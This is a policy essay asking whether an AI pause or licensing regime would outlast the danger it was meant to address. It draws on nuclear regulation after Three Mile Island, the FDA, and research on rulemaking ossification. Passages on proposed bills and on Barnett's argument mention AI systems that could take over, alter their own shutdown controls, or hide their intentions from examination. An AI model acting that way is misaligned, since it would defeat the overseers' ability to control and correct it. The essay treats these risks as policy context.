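# Would an AI Pause Outlast Its Reasons? Regulatory Ossification and the Nuclear Power Precedent

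## Pauses, licences and the nuclear comparison

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a handful of companies build. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and legislators have proposed that governments halt some of this work or require a licence for it. They fear systems that people could not control, or that would help someone make biological weapons. If a government imposes such a restriction, it will eventually have to decide how to end it.

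Suppose Congress passes a pause in 2027. The companies comply, a new agency hires staff and writes rules, and by 2037 none of the feared systems has appeared. Congress or the agency must then decide whether to lift the restrictions. Ten quiet years do not settle the matter, because we would expect them whether the danger had been imaginary or the restrictions had worked. But if research in the meantime gave good grounds for thinking the danger remote, would the rules loosen, or would they stay in force out of inertia and because the agency that runs them has its own reasons to keep them?

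People who expect AI pauses and licences to stay in place often cite American nuclear power. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident exposed the public to very little radiation, but the federal regulator tightened its rules. For decades afterwards, American utilities started almost no new reactors.

### What a pause or a licence would forbid

A moratorium, or pause, is a ban that its makers present as temporary when they impose it. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the best-known proposal for an AI pause, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data. The pause was to be voluntary, and no leading laboratory stopped.

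Later proposals would write a pause into law and tie its end to an event instead of a date. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out a takeover that disempowers humanity. The bill would also halt the development of advanced AI in general until a new federal agency is running and has established clear rules and a procedure for reviewing models. People who broke either prohibition could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has poor prospects in a Republican Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), but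 it shows what legislators mean by a pause.

Once the new agency had its rules, the Sanders and Casar pause would become a licensing regime, in which an activity is forbidden until a public body approves each case. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing to measures such as an English act of 1552 that required licences for alehouses in order to control disorder in them. Wheeler points out that a licence shuts out everyone who lacks one and also imposes duties on whoever holds it.

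Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill that same month with a similar sequence. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it.

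Both plans end the ban when an agency opens, writes its rules and starts to give approvals. This can happen without anyone finding that the danger has fallen. A licensing regime with no promised end then replaces the ban. So in the imagined 2037, the original pause might be long over and the dispute would be about the licences.

Either kind of restriction can apply at several points in the making of an AI system. A rule on large training runs prevents a model from existing. A rule on releases still lets a company train the model and use it internally, so it does little against a system that gets out of control before anyone sells it. Governments can also control access to the highly specialised chips that the most advanced models need, as *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (Scharre, 2024) argues. Khanna's agency would regulate the chips as well as the models.

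Rules that allow an activity but make it impossible or unprofitable in practice also amount to a de facto ban. An AI agency with the power to license training runs might require a proof of safety that no engineer knows how to give, or take four years to review a model that would be out of date in one. Insurance could have the same effect. Khanna's plan would require companies to hold extensive liability insurance before they release a model, and if no insurer offered it at a price they could afford, no company could release a model. Legislators would never have voted for that outcome, and they might not notice it for some time.

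The phrase "AI moratorium" has also named a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI, which is a different matter.

### Reactor licences and Three Mile Island

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to make heat, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down because the fission products are radioactive. Operators therefore have to keep water moving over the core at all times. If they fail, the fuel can melt, and radioactive material may escape.

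In the United States, a company may not build or run a nuclear power plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. Traditionally, a utility needed a construction permit to build the plant and then an operating licence to run it. The NRC decided whether to grant the operating licence after the utility had spent most of the money. It also inspects running plants and can require changes to a plant it has already approved.

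The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident, which began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor failed, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve stuck open after the pressure fell, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They had no gauge for the water level over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a separate tank that regulates pressure. That level was high, and they cut back the emergency cooling water because they feared the tank would fill completely. They also turned off the main coolant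 pumps, which had begun to shake. The water level in the reactor vessel dropped, and the core overheated and partly melted.

Very little radiation reached the public. The most quoted figure, an average dose of 1.7 millirem, comes from testimony that Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, gave to a Senate committee that May. Corey's *A Brief Review of the Accident at Three Mile Island* explains the arithmetic. Califano put the collective dose, the sum of everyone's individual doses, at 3,500 person-rem. Dividing that among the 2 million people who lived within 50 miles gives about 1.7 thousandths of a rem each. This average covers a wide region, and some of the plant's neighbours received more. The NRC now puts the average at about 1 millirem, and the most that anyone at the edge of the site could have received at under 100. A chest X-ray delivers about 6 millirem,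 and natural sources in that part of Pennsylvania deliver 100 to 125 a year. The average dose was therefore less than a week of natural background radiation, and the highest possible dose off the site was about a year's worth.

At the time, the Environmental Protection Agency used a formula of one additional fatal cancer for every 5,000 person-rem. Applied to Califano's figure, it yields 0.7 additional deaths in a population where doctors would have expected about 325,000 people to die of cancer anyway. Plant workers received higher doses than the public. By Corey's count, three of them received between three and four rem, above the quarterly limit of three rem.

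Later investigations, including work at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, found negligible effects on physical health. Some studies disagree. Datesman (2020), for instance, recalculated exposure to the xenon gas the plant released and arrived at reference doses hundreds of times higher than the accepted maximum. But the low dose estimates rest on separate studies by several federal departments and the state, and on thousands of samples of air, water, milk and soil, so one recalculation is not enough to overturn them. The clearest harm was mental distress among nearby residents and the plant's workers.

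Some of that distress came from a mistake at the NRC. Hydrogen had collected in the reactor vessel, and for a day and a half the agency's technicians believed it might explode. It could not have, because the vessel held almost no oxygen. "We fouled up," said Roger Mattson, the NRC's director of systems safety, about a month later. Corey complains that the newspapers gave this admission far less room than the scare, though as vice-chairman of Commonwealth Edison, a utility with its own reactors, he had an interest in saying so. Writing in 1979, he also thought that the fuel had probably not melted, but later examination of the core showed that much of it had. Knowledge of the accident kept changing for years, and not always in the industry's favour.

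The NRC says its oversight then became "broader and more robust". It demanded stronger equipment and better operator training, and it expanded a programme under which at least two inspectors live near each plant and work only there. The agency credits these changes with making reactors significantly safer. It is judging its own rules, but the claim is plausible given how large a part confused operators and misleading instruments had played. The tightening did not last for ever either. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that in 2026 the NRC proposed to overhaul its licensing rules under a presidential order to encourage new reactors.

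### Nuclear regulation as a model and as a warning

Nuclear power interests people who think about AI regulation because it is a working example of something they want or fear. The industry has a few large builders, a useful product and a small chance of a very large accident, and a federal agency decides case by case who may operate. When explaining his bill, Sanders compared the catastrophe he feared from AI to Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986.

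The comparison entered American politics at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. When a senator suggested the NRC as a model, Altman called it "a great analogy". People outside the industry have since taken up the idea. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) names the NRC first among the precedents for the agency he wants, although he leaves open whether it should have the power to license. Khanna (2026) asked for an agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", with certification before release.

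Some AI proposals borrow from nuclear regulation in detail. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper, notes that the government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. AI has no such scale, and the paper proposes that federal agencies and the national laboratories write one within six months. It would also place federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, as is done at banks and nuclear plants. The obvious precedent is the NRC's resident inspector program, which the agency expanded because of Three Mile Island. AI reformers therefore admire part of the same tightening that the NRC's critics complain about.

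Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety engineering, wants AI systems to be engineered as rigorously as nuclear plants but opposes a general licence for AI, although writers on both sides sometimes count her among the supporters of nuclear-style licensing. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023), an essay first published in TIME, explains that engineers make a nuclear plant safe by examining every component, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a large one. She wants the same rigour for AI systems already in use, and she thinks that companies which cannot prevent present harms have no basis for claiming that they could control greater ones. She argues that because AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, a licensing law would reach far into computing as a whole and reserve basic tools for a privileged few. She also observes that Altman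 proposed licences for future systems while warning that OpenAI might leave Europe's market if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act. A government could require the engineering practices she recommends without giving any agency the power to forbid a model.

The case against the comparison appeared in the libertarian magazine Reason on the day of the hearing. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* says the NRC has "basically regulated the nuclear power industry to near death", and blames the agency for deaths from air pollution and for greenhouse gases that more reactors would have avoided. On this view, an AI agency built the same way would withhold large benefits and add very little safety. The article is short and gives no figures for its nuclear claims, but the argument has become standard.

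Wheeler, who has run a licensing system, objects to licensing on other grounds. In the Brookings essay he recalls that holders of broadcasting licences gradually persuaded the government to drop their public duties, but kept their protection from competitors. He describes a regulator that became too obliging, whereas the NRC's critics describe one that was too strict, but in both accounts the restriction on newcomers survives. Wheeler adds that anybody can run a freely published AI model without permission, much as pirate stations broadcast from attics in Brooklyn.

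AI regulation could follow other precedents. Some in the industry and the administration lean towards a body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disagrees with him, arguing that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. The fear of a pause that never ends draws on the licensing of nuclear power stations, which is separate from inspecting states for bomb programmes.

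The favourable and hostile accounts of the NRC could both be true, since its rules may have made reactors safer and also too expensive to build. The hostile account is harder to establish, because it requires both that the rules were stricter than the danger warranted and that they stopped construction. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) blames the regulatory response for "a de facto moratorium" on new plants, but concedes that utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, that demand for electricity was growing too slowly to absorb the plants on order, and that costs were already overrunning.

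## What it means for a restriction to ossify

To say that the NRC's rules were stricter than the danger warranted, one needs some idea of how strict they should have been. Let D be the best current estimate of a danger, R the restriction in force, and R*(D) the restriction that a danger of size D warrants. The restriction has ossified when R remains stricter than R*(D) long after D has fallen and evidence for the fall has become available.

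D is the danger the activity would pose without restrictions. If D meant observed harm, every rule that worked would seem unnecessary because it had reduced that harm. R*(D) also depends on what people lose while the restriction lasts.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), works out one version of R*(D). He asks how long to delay superintelligence if waiting makes it safer but people meanwhile go on dying of diseases it might cure. In his simplest model people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if the launch succeeds, while a failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure starts at p₀, and safety research shrinks it at a continuous rate r. The delay that gives the most expected years of life is

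t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, the model recommends no delay. Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. A starting risk of 50% then warrants a wait of a little over nine years, a risk of 20% warrants about eight months, and anything below roughly 19% warrants no wait at all. By this standard, a regulator that began with an estimate of 50%, learned that the true figure was 10%, and enforced the nine-year pause anyway would be keeping R above R*(D).

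Bostrom's model counts only people alive today. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett 2023) cites an older paper in which Bostrom took a utilitarian view that included future generations, and concluded that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent collapse) by one percentage point might be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. So two people can agree about D but disagree about whether a restriction has ossified, because they differ on whose lives count.

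### Persistence, ratchets and capture

A restriction can be old, costly and unpopular without having ossified. If D has fallen little or not at all, R may still match R*(D). Even a small D can warrant a strict rule if the feared harm is very large and irreversible. Stability also has some value. Nielson (2018) argues in *Sticky Regulations* that hard-to-change rules reassure firms that the government will not overturn them before a long-term investment has paid off. A regulator may therefore have good reason not to relax a rule every time estimates of D dip.

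A regulatory ratchet is a pattern in which rules tighten after alarms and do not loosen afterwards. It often ends in ossification, but if each accident revealed an existing danger, each tightening was overdue and R may never have exceeded R*(D). A rule can also ossify without a ratchet, when a legislature sets it once and the danger later shrinks. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation, reports that every president since Carter has seen a need to prune the stock of federal rules, and that their reviews have hardly changed it. That fits a ratchet, but the total number of rules does not show how many are stricter than they should be.

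Capture means a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. It can cause ossification, since established firms may want to keep a licence requirement that shuts out competitors, but it can also make a regulator too lax. The broadcasting rules that Wheeler criticises ended up too lax on incumbents and too strict on newcomers. Representing the rules by a single letter R hides this difference, so anyone who alleges ossification should say which part of the rules has ossified.

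### The older meaning in American law

American lawyers already use "ossification" to mean that new rules have become too hard to make. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, blamed the procedures that federal agencies must follow. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and explain its final decision. From the 1970s, judges also took a "hard look" at the agency's reasons, presidents demanded cost-benefit analyses and Congress required further studies. McGarity feared that agencies would abandon useful rules or replace them with informal guidance, so ossification in this original sense was largely a complaint that agencies could not restrict enough.

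McGarity credited the word "ossification" to Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, who had used it at a conference in 1990. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, asked Elliott where he got it, and he thought he had probably used a medical metaphor because his wife was then in medical school.

The Yackees also tested the theory on 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, comparing the years up to 1975 with the years after. In the later period, the department issued over 50% more rules a year and finished 88% of the rules it proposed, compared with 89% before. It became slower, completing about 65% of successful proposals within a year, down from about 90%, although it still completed 90% within two years. The Yackees concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem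 was weak.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the theory concerns only high-stakes, controversial rules, which he puts at roughly a hundred a year across the government. He also argued that the Yackees began measuring too late, since an agency may work on a rule for years before publishing a proposal. In a study he cited of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings, the stage before publication took four years on average and the stage after it another year and a half. Both sides can be right if agencies handle routine rules quickly and contentious ones slowly. A decision to relax the licensing of reactors or advanced AI would surely be contentious.

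Procedure slows an agency whether it wants to tighten a rule or loosen it. The Cato Institute's *Repealing Rules* describes how, in the early 1980s, an appeals court reversed the government's repeal of a requirement for passive restraints in cars, such as airbags. The Supreme Court took up the case, and its 1983 ruling became the leading authority for hard look review. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* recounts how, after 2017, courts blocked several of the first Trump administration's attempts to suspend rules it disliked because agencies had not asked for public comments. A later White House memorandum, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, lists ossification among the obstacles to the administration's agenda.

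Slow procedure can explain why R lags behind R*(D), but it would produce the same lag when a danger rose. Ossification as defined here covers only the lag after a danger falls. The figures from Pierce and the Yackees help clarify "long after" in that definition. A regulator that has not relaxed a major rule two years after the evidence arrived may simply be working at the usual speed, but procedure alone is a poor explanation for a ten-year delay.

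Agencies change their rules more often than the word "ossified" suggests. In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wagner, West and colleagues, including McGarity himself, traced 183 rules on workplace safety, broadcasting and toxic chemicals, and found that agencies had revised 73% of them at least once. Pressure from regulated firms prompted many of the 462 revisions, which suggests that agencies listen to complaints about burdens. But many revisions were minor, a revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, and the researchers warn against extending their findings to agencies as different as the NRC. *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (2008) addresses the question more directly by examining how well agencies update existing rules when the science behind them changes.

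### How a danger comes to look remote

Suppose that in 2032 most experts come to believe that the AI systems they feared are forty years away, when they had previously said five. Governments could then reasonably loosen the rules on present systems and perhaps wind down an agency for a while, even though they would have learned little about how dangerous the feared systems will be when they arrive. But a pause can itself lengthen the forecast, in which case lifting the pause would shorten it again, so the relevant forecast is one that assumes no pause.

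A better reason to lift a ban is that safety methods have succeeded. If engineers find a reliable way to keep a system under control, the danger has fallen, at least for developers who use the method. A requirement to use the method should then replace the ban and stay in place.

Governments would still need good evidence that the method works. Bostrom models a safety test in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. He writes that such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible".

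Companies may also run a technology for ten years without a disaster. If the true chance of disaster was 30% a year, such a decade would occur less than 3% of the time, so it is strong evidence against a risk that large. But a decade without disaster would be 90% likely if the chance was 1% a year and 99% likely if it was 0.1%, so it should shift the odds between those two possibilities by a factor of only about 1.1. A clean record can therefore justify dropping rules against frequent harms, but it barely weakens the case for rules against rare catastrophes.

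### Two hard cases

Imagine a speed limit outside a school where no driver has hit a child for twenty years. D is the danger without the limit, so if drivers would speed up again, D has not fallen and the limit has not ossified, even though residents might say the danger has passed. The definition gives the right answer here, but it is harder to apply because nobody observes how people would drive without the limit.

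Evidence about D then has to come from outside the clean record, perhaps from places with looser rules, from near misses, or from a change in the technology that makes the old kind of accident impossible. The regulator should also be able to say which accidents its rules prevent and how. Otherwise it could claim credit for every year without an accident, and no critic could show that a restriction had ossified.

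A paused technology is harder to judge because it produces no safety record, and years without accidents under a pause that everyone obeys are not evidence about the danger. For this reason, Barnett expects that a temporary pause on AI would be extended by default. He knows of no way to prove that a new AI system is safe, since it might hide its intentions even from close examination, and he doubts that developers could meet that standard within decades. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest once they can study the actual system. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. A pause that prevents the system from being built postpones this progress.

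By the definition, such a pause never ossifies, even if it was unnecessary all along, because the best estimate of the danger never falls. But R*(D) should allow small, contained experiments whenever what they could reveal is worth more than the risk of running them. A pause that forbids even those is stricter than R*(D) from its first day, which is a flaw in its design rather than an effect of age. If no experiment is safe enough, the pause fits the evidence for as long as that remains true, even if someone who knew all the facts would lift it.

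Bostrom warns of a moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". This could happen because officials ignore good evidence or because the pause keeps evidence from appearing. The public loses the same benefits either way, but a more responsive regulator would solve the problem only in the first case.

### The argument from ossification and its expected cost

Critics who cite nuclear power as a warning about AI regulation seldom spell out the whole argument. It runs as follows:

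1. A government creates a body to restrict an activity, in answer to a danger.
2. The danger later comes to look remote, and the evidence for this is good.
3. The body keeps its restrictions anyway.
4. The excess restriction costs a great deal.
5. So the expected cost of excess restriction counts against creating the body.

The conclusion is modest. A government could accept it and create the body regardless, if it expected the body to do more good than harm. How much weight the argument deserves depends on the size of the cost:

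expected cost = p × q × T × c

Here p is the chance that the danger recedes, q is the chance that the restriction ossifies if the danger recedes, T is the number of years of excess restriction, and c is the cost per year. c includes only the cost of the part of R above R*(D), because the rest of the restriction would be worth having anyway.

In an invented example where p is 50%, q is 40%, T is 20 years and c is $50 billion a year, the expected cost is $200 billion. If the yearly cost starts at $50 billion and grows by 5% a year, the expected cost rises to about $330 billion. Such growth is plausible for a technology that would have kept improving, and Barnett suggests that the drawbacks of a pause could increase with its length. For AI, c might also include deaths. Bostrom estimates that about 170,000 people die every day and thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths.

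Barnett puts the chance at between 10% and 50% that society will adopt legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end. This estimate differs from q because it includes futures in which AI stays dangerous and the restrictions remain justified, whereas q covers only futures in which the danger has receded.

The value of q also depends on who imposes the restriction. Bostrom points out that a leading company's voluntary pause ends once a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the technology. He thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

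These costs have to be weighed against the harm that the restriction prevents. If the same body had a 1% chance of averting a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, its expected benefit would be $1 trillion, five times the $200 billion cost in the first example. If the chance were 0.1%, the benefit would be $100 billion, half the cost. The body should also get some credit if the danger recedes because a pause gave researchers time to make the technology safe. The nuclear record can help estimate q, T and c because it shows what one agency did over several decades, but the chance that the danger from AI will recede has to be judged from evidence about AI.

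## Why a regulator might keep rules it no longer needs

Whether a restriction outlives the danger it was meant to prevent depends on what officials do once reassuring evidence arrives. Economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why officials might do nothing. Much of their evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. Approving a drug differs from repealing a rule, but in both cases officials must choose between permitting something that might do harm and leaving things as they are.

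### Blame for harm, credit for benefit

Critics of the FDA argue in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* that its officials guard far more carefully against wrongly approving a drug than against wrongly refusing one, because the harm from a wrong approval is easier to see. Reporters can film a patient injured by an approved drug, and Congress can summon the officials responsible. If a patient dies because the FDA held back a drug, even the family may never learn that the drug existed.

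In an illustrative case with invented numbers, approving a product would bring the public 200 units of benefit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, so the public would gain 190 on average. The official who decides gets 1% of the credit for the benefit, a gain of 2 units, and 50% of the blame for the expected harm, a loss of 5, so she refuses. If only one of these shares changed, she would approve only if her share of the blame fell below 20% (2 of the 10 units) or her share of the credit rose above 2.5% (5 of the 200 units).

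With the same numbers, the public gains from approval whenever the chance of harm is below 1 in 50, but the regulator approves only when it is below 1 in 2,500. Unequal blame can therefore keep a restriction in place long after R*(D) has fallen to zero, though she should eventually approve if the danger keeps shrinking.

FDA officials have described this calculation themselves. In the early 1980s Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but would not sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". At about the same time, Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training course for FDA officials and asked why they would not base decisions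 on their best estimates of risk (*Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, 2015). Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that had caused severe birth defects in Europe. *The Invisible Graveyard* (Pandolfi) quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, who could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but said that the hearings criticising approvals were too many to count.

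These are Miller's recollections, and he became a prominent critic of the FDA. But people outside the agency reason in the same way. Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two drugs used in medical scans. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. To minimize expected deaths, the judges should have chosen the new drug, but 57% chose the old one, mostly because they feared greater liability if a patient died from a drug with uncertain risks.

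In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) found that the conventional standard for drug trials was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. By convention, a trial may carry a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does not work. They weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of refusing a good one, and calculated that the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. A habit of applying one number to every disease explains this pattern better than fear of blame does, since fear of blame alone would make the FDA too strict about everything.

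### Budgets, fees and mission

Officials might also keep a rule because it supports their budget. The NRC must recover about 100% of its annual budget through fees, apart from some excluded items, and it charges applicants for every hour its staff spend on them. The standard rate rose to $337 an hour in 2026, according to the NRC. However, Congress sets the budget and the fees only repay it, so an extra thousand hours of review on one application does not give the agency more to spend.

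The fees can also preserve old rules less directly. The NRC wrote most of its rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs require extra regulatory work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which promotes advanced reactors, notes that the first company to apply pays the NRC to develop procedures and train staff, which also benefits later applicants. Companies therefore have a reason to let somebody else go first. Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* (2021) reports that the fee system also limits the agency's ability to rewrite its rules broadly. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, recalled in World Nuclear News' *NRC fees must change to enable innovation, says panel* that fees were very low when utilities were licensing the present fleet in the 1960s and 1970s.

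Drug companies pay fees too, and their fees coincided with faster decisions. A 1992 law let the FDA charge the fees in return for meeting deadlines. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median approval time fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for priority drugs. The FDA told Congress in 1997 that it was approving drugs as fast as, or faster than, any country with comparable standards. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes critics' later fears that industry money had compromised the agency and was letting unsafe drugs reach the market.

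The effect of fees on a regulator therefore depends on the conditions attached to them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that FDA approval decisions clustered just before deadlines. Faster reviews may be less safe, though, since Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite evidence that drugs with longer reviews caused fewer adverse reactions. The NRC introduced fixed caps on some of its fees in 2026. Even the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute objects, in *NRC Fee Reform Should Improve Performance, Not Impose Rigid Caps*, that the proposed caps do not fit how licensing works.

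An agency's legal mission matters for a similar reason. Officials who answer only for safety have no duty to consider the electricity that an unbuilt reactor would have produced. In July 2024 Congress told the NRC to regulate in a way that, as the NRC quotes the act, "is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), the agency at first replied that "efficient" meant what it had meant in the principles it adopted in 1991. The NRC dropped that interpretation within about six months, and in January 2025 it approved a new mission statement that commits it to "enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025), though a mission statement is easier to change than the rules beneath it.

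Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, doubts that officials chase budgets and power. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), he calls the power-hungry FDA a myth. He says its officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health, and that they often disagree sharply among themselves.

### The work of repealing a rule

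The procedures that slow American rulemaking matter most for repeals, because the agency has to do the work of repealing a rule, while companies and their customers bear the cost of keeping it. Agency staff must draft the proposal, answer the comments and perhaps defend the decision in court. An official with other work to do can therefore rationally leave a useless rule in place for years.

The NRC has at least one rule that it never claimed to need. After the attacks of September 2001, it spent most of a decade on a requirement that designers of new reactors analyse the impact of a large airliner, and issued it in 2009. In Atomic Insights' *Unnecessary rules should be eliminated*, Rod Adams, who invests in nuclear companies, quotes the commission describing the protection as a safety enhancement that was "not necessary for adequate protection". The commission also exempted every reactor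 then running. Adams wants the rule repealed, but expects resistance from people who spent years writing it and would not like to think they had wasted their time.

But new restrictions face the same delays as repeals, and agencies often revise rules when regulated firms press them to. Repeal is hardest when nobody presses for it. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires unless its supporters get it renewed, so nobody has to press for repeal.

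### Established firms and barriers to entry

Some companies may want a rule to stay. The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors, and he advised researchers to infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) quotes an example that Kip Viscusi gave in 1992. Federal safety officials had limited the cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had bought the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes, because a newcomer would have to buy the same equipment before it could compete.

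Large drug companies have also done well under strict regulation. After a 1962 law required drug makers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, innovation fell more at small firms than at large ones. Later studies found that companies with more staff and more applications got faster approvals. Stigler would have taken this as evidence of capture.

Carpenter shows that an uncaptured regulator could produce the same result. In his model, officials watch the harm that appears in trials of a product,

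X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random variation that accumulates over time t, and σ sets how noisy the results are. Approving a bad product would damage the agency's reputation, and the agency cannot easily take an approval back. Officials therefore wait until the gain from approving exceeds both the expected damage and the value of whatever more they could learn by waiting. They know more about a company that has applied many times before, so they reach that point sooner, even if its safety record is worse than average. A large company can also survive a delay that would bankrupt a small one. It gains from the system without having influenced anyone.

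Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, find that wrong refusals should fall mainly on small firms when testing is short and mainly on large firms when it is long. Stigler's method of inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits is therefore unreliable.

A rule's survival may depend on whether established firms will have to meet it again, regardless of whether they asked for it. Drug companies need approval for every new product, so even the largest wanted faster reviews, and industry representatives helped design the 1992 law. The owner of a running reactor, by contrast, may not need another construction permit for decades. Some industry leaders had little to gain from repeal of the aircraft rule, and when Adams was preparing his article against it, they worried that the article might reopen the question of whether existing reactors should comply.

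### Standards without a stopping point

A regulator also needs to know when a product is safe enough. Some standards set no such threshold. ALARA, for example, requires operators to keep reducing radiation doses wherever they reasonably can. A demand for proof of safety has the same defect if officials take it literally. As Viscusi and Zeckhauser note, no trial can show that a risk is zero, because the harm may not have occurred yet among the people tested.

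Caution can also accumulate without anyone noticing. An analyst may estimate a risk by multiplying several uncertain quantities, choosing for each a pessimistic value with only a 5% chance of being too low. Each choice looks moderate, but the product is more extreme than any of them. In estimates by the Environmental Protection Agency, it lay beyond the 99th percentile of the actual risk. Setting a separate limit on each kind of harm can also mislead. When Zeckhauser's wife had advanced breast cancer, her doctors were reluctant to give her a bone marrow transplant because the procedure killed 4% of patients. When pressed, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. A rule against any treatment with a death rate of 3% or more would have ruled out the transplant without considering this gain.

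Viscusi and Zeckhauser go further and argue that regulators should sometimes prefer the uncertain option, because they can learn from it. Suppose a patient needs treatment in two successive periods. One treatment is known to work half the time. The other also works half the time on average, but its true success rate could equally well be anything from 0% to 100%. With the known treatment the patient can expect one healthy period. If the patient starts with the uncertain treatment and it works, its estimated success rate rises to two thirds, and the patient should stay with it. If it fails, the patient can switch to the known one. The expected number of healthy periods is then

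½ × (1 + ⅔) + ½ × ½ ≈ 1.08

All of the gain comes from being able to switch after a failure. Carpenter's regulator expects approval to be hard to reverse, and can learn by waiting and asking for more studies. Which approach is better depends on whether studies can supply the missing evidence and whether a mistake can be undone. If the harm would be irreversible, Carpenter's regulator has the better case for waiting, as long as it is learning from the studies.

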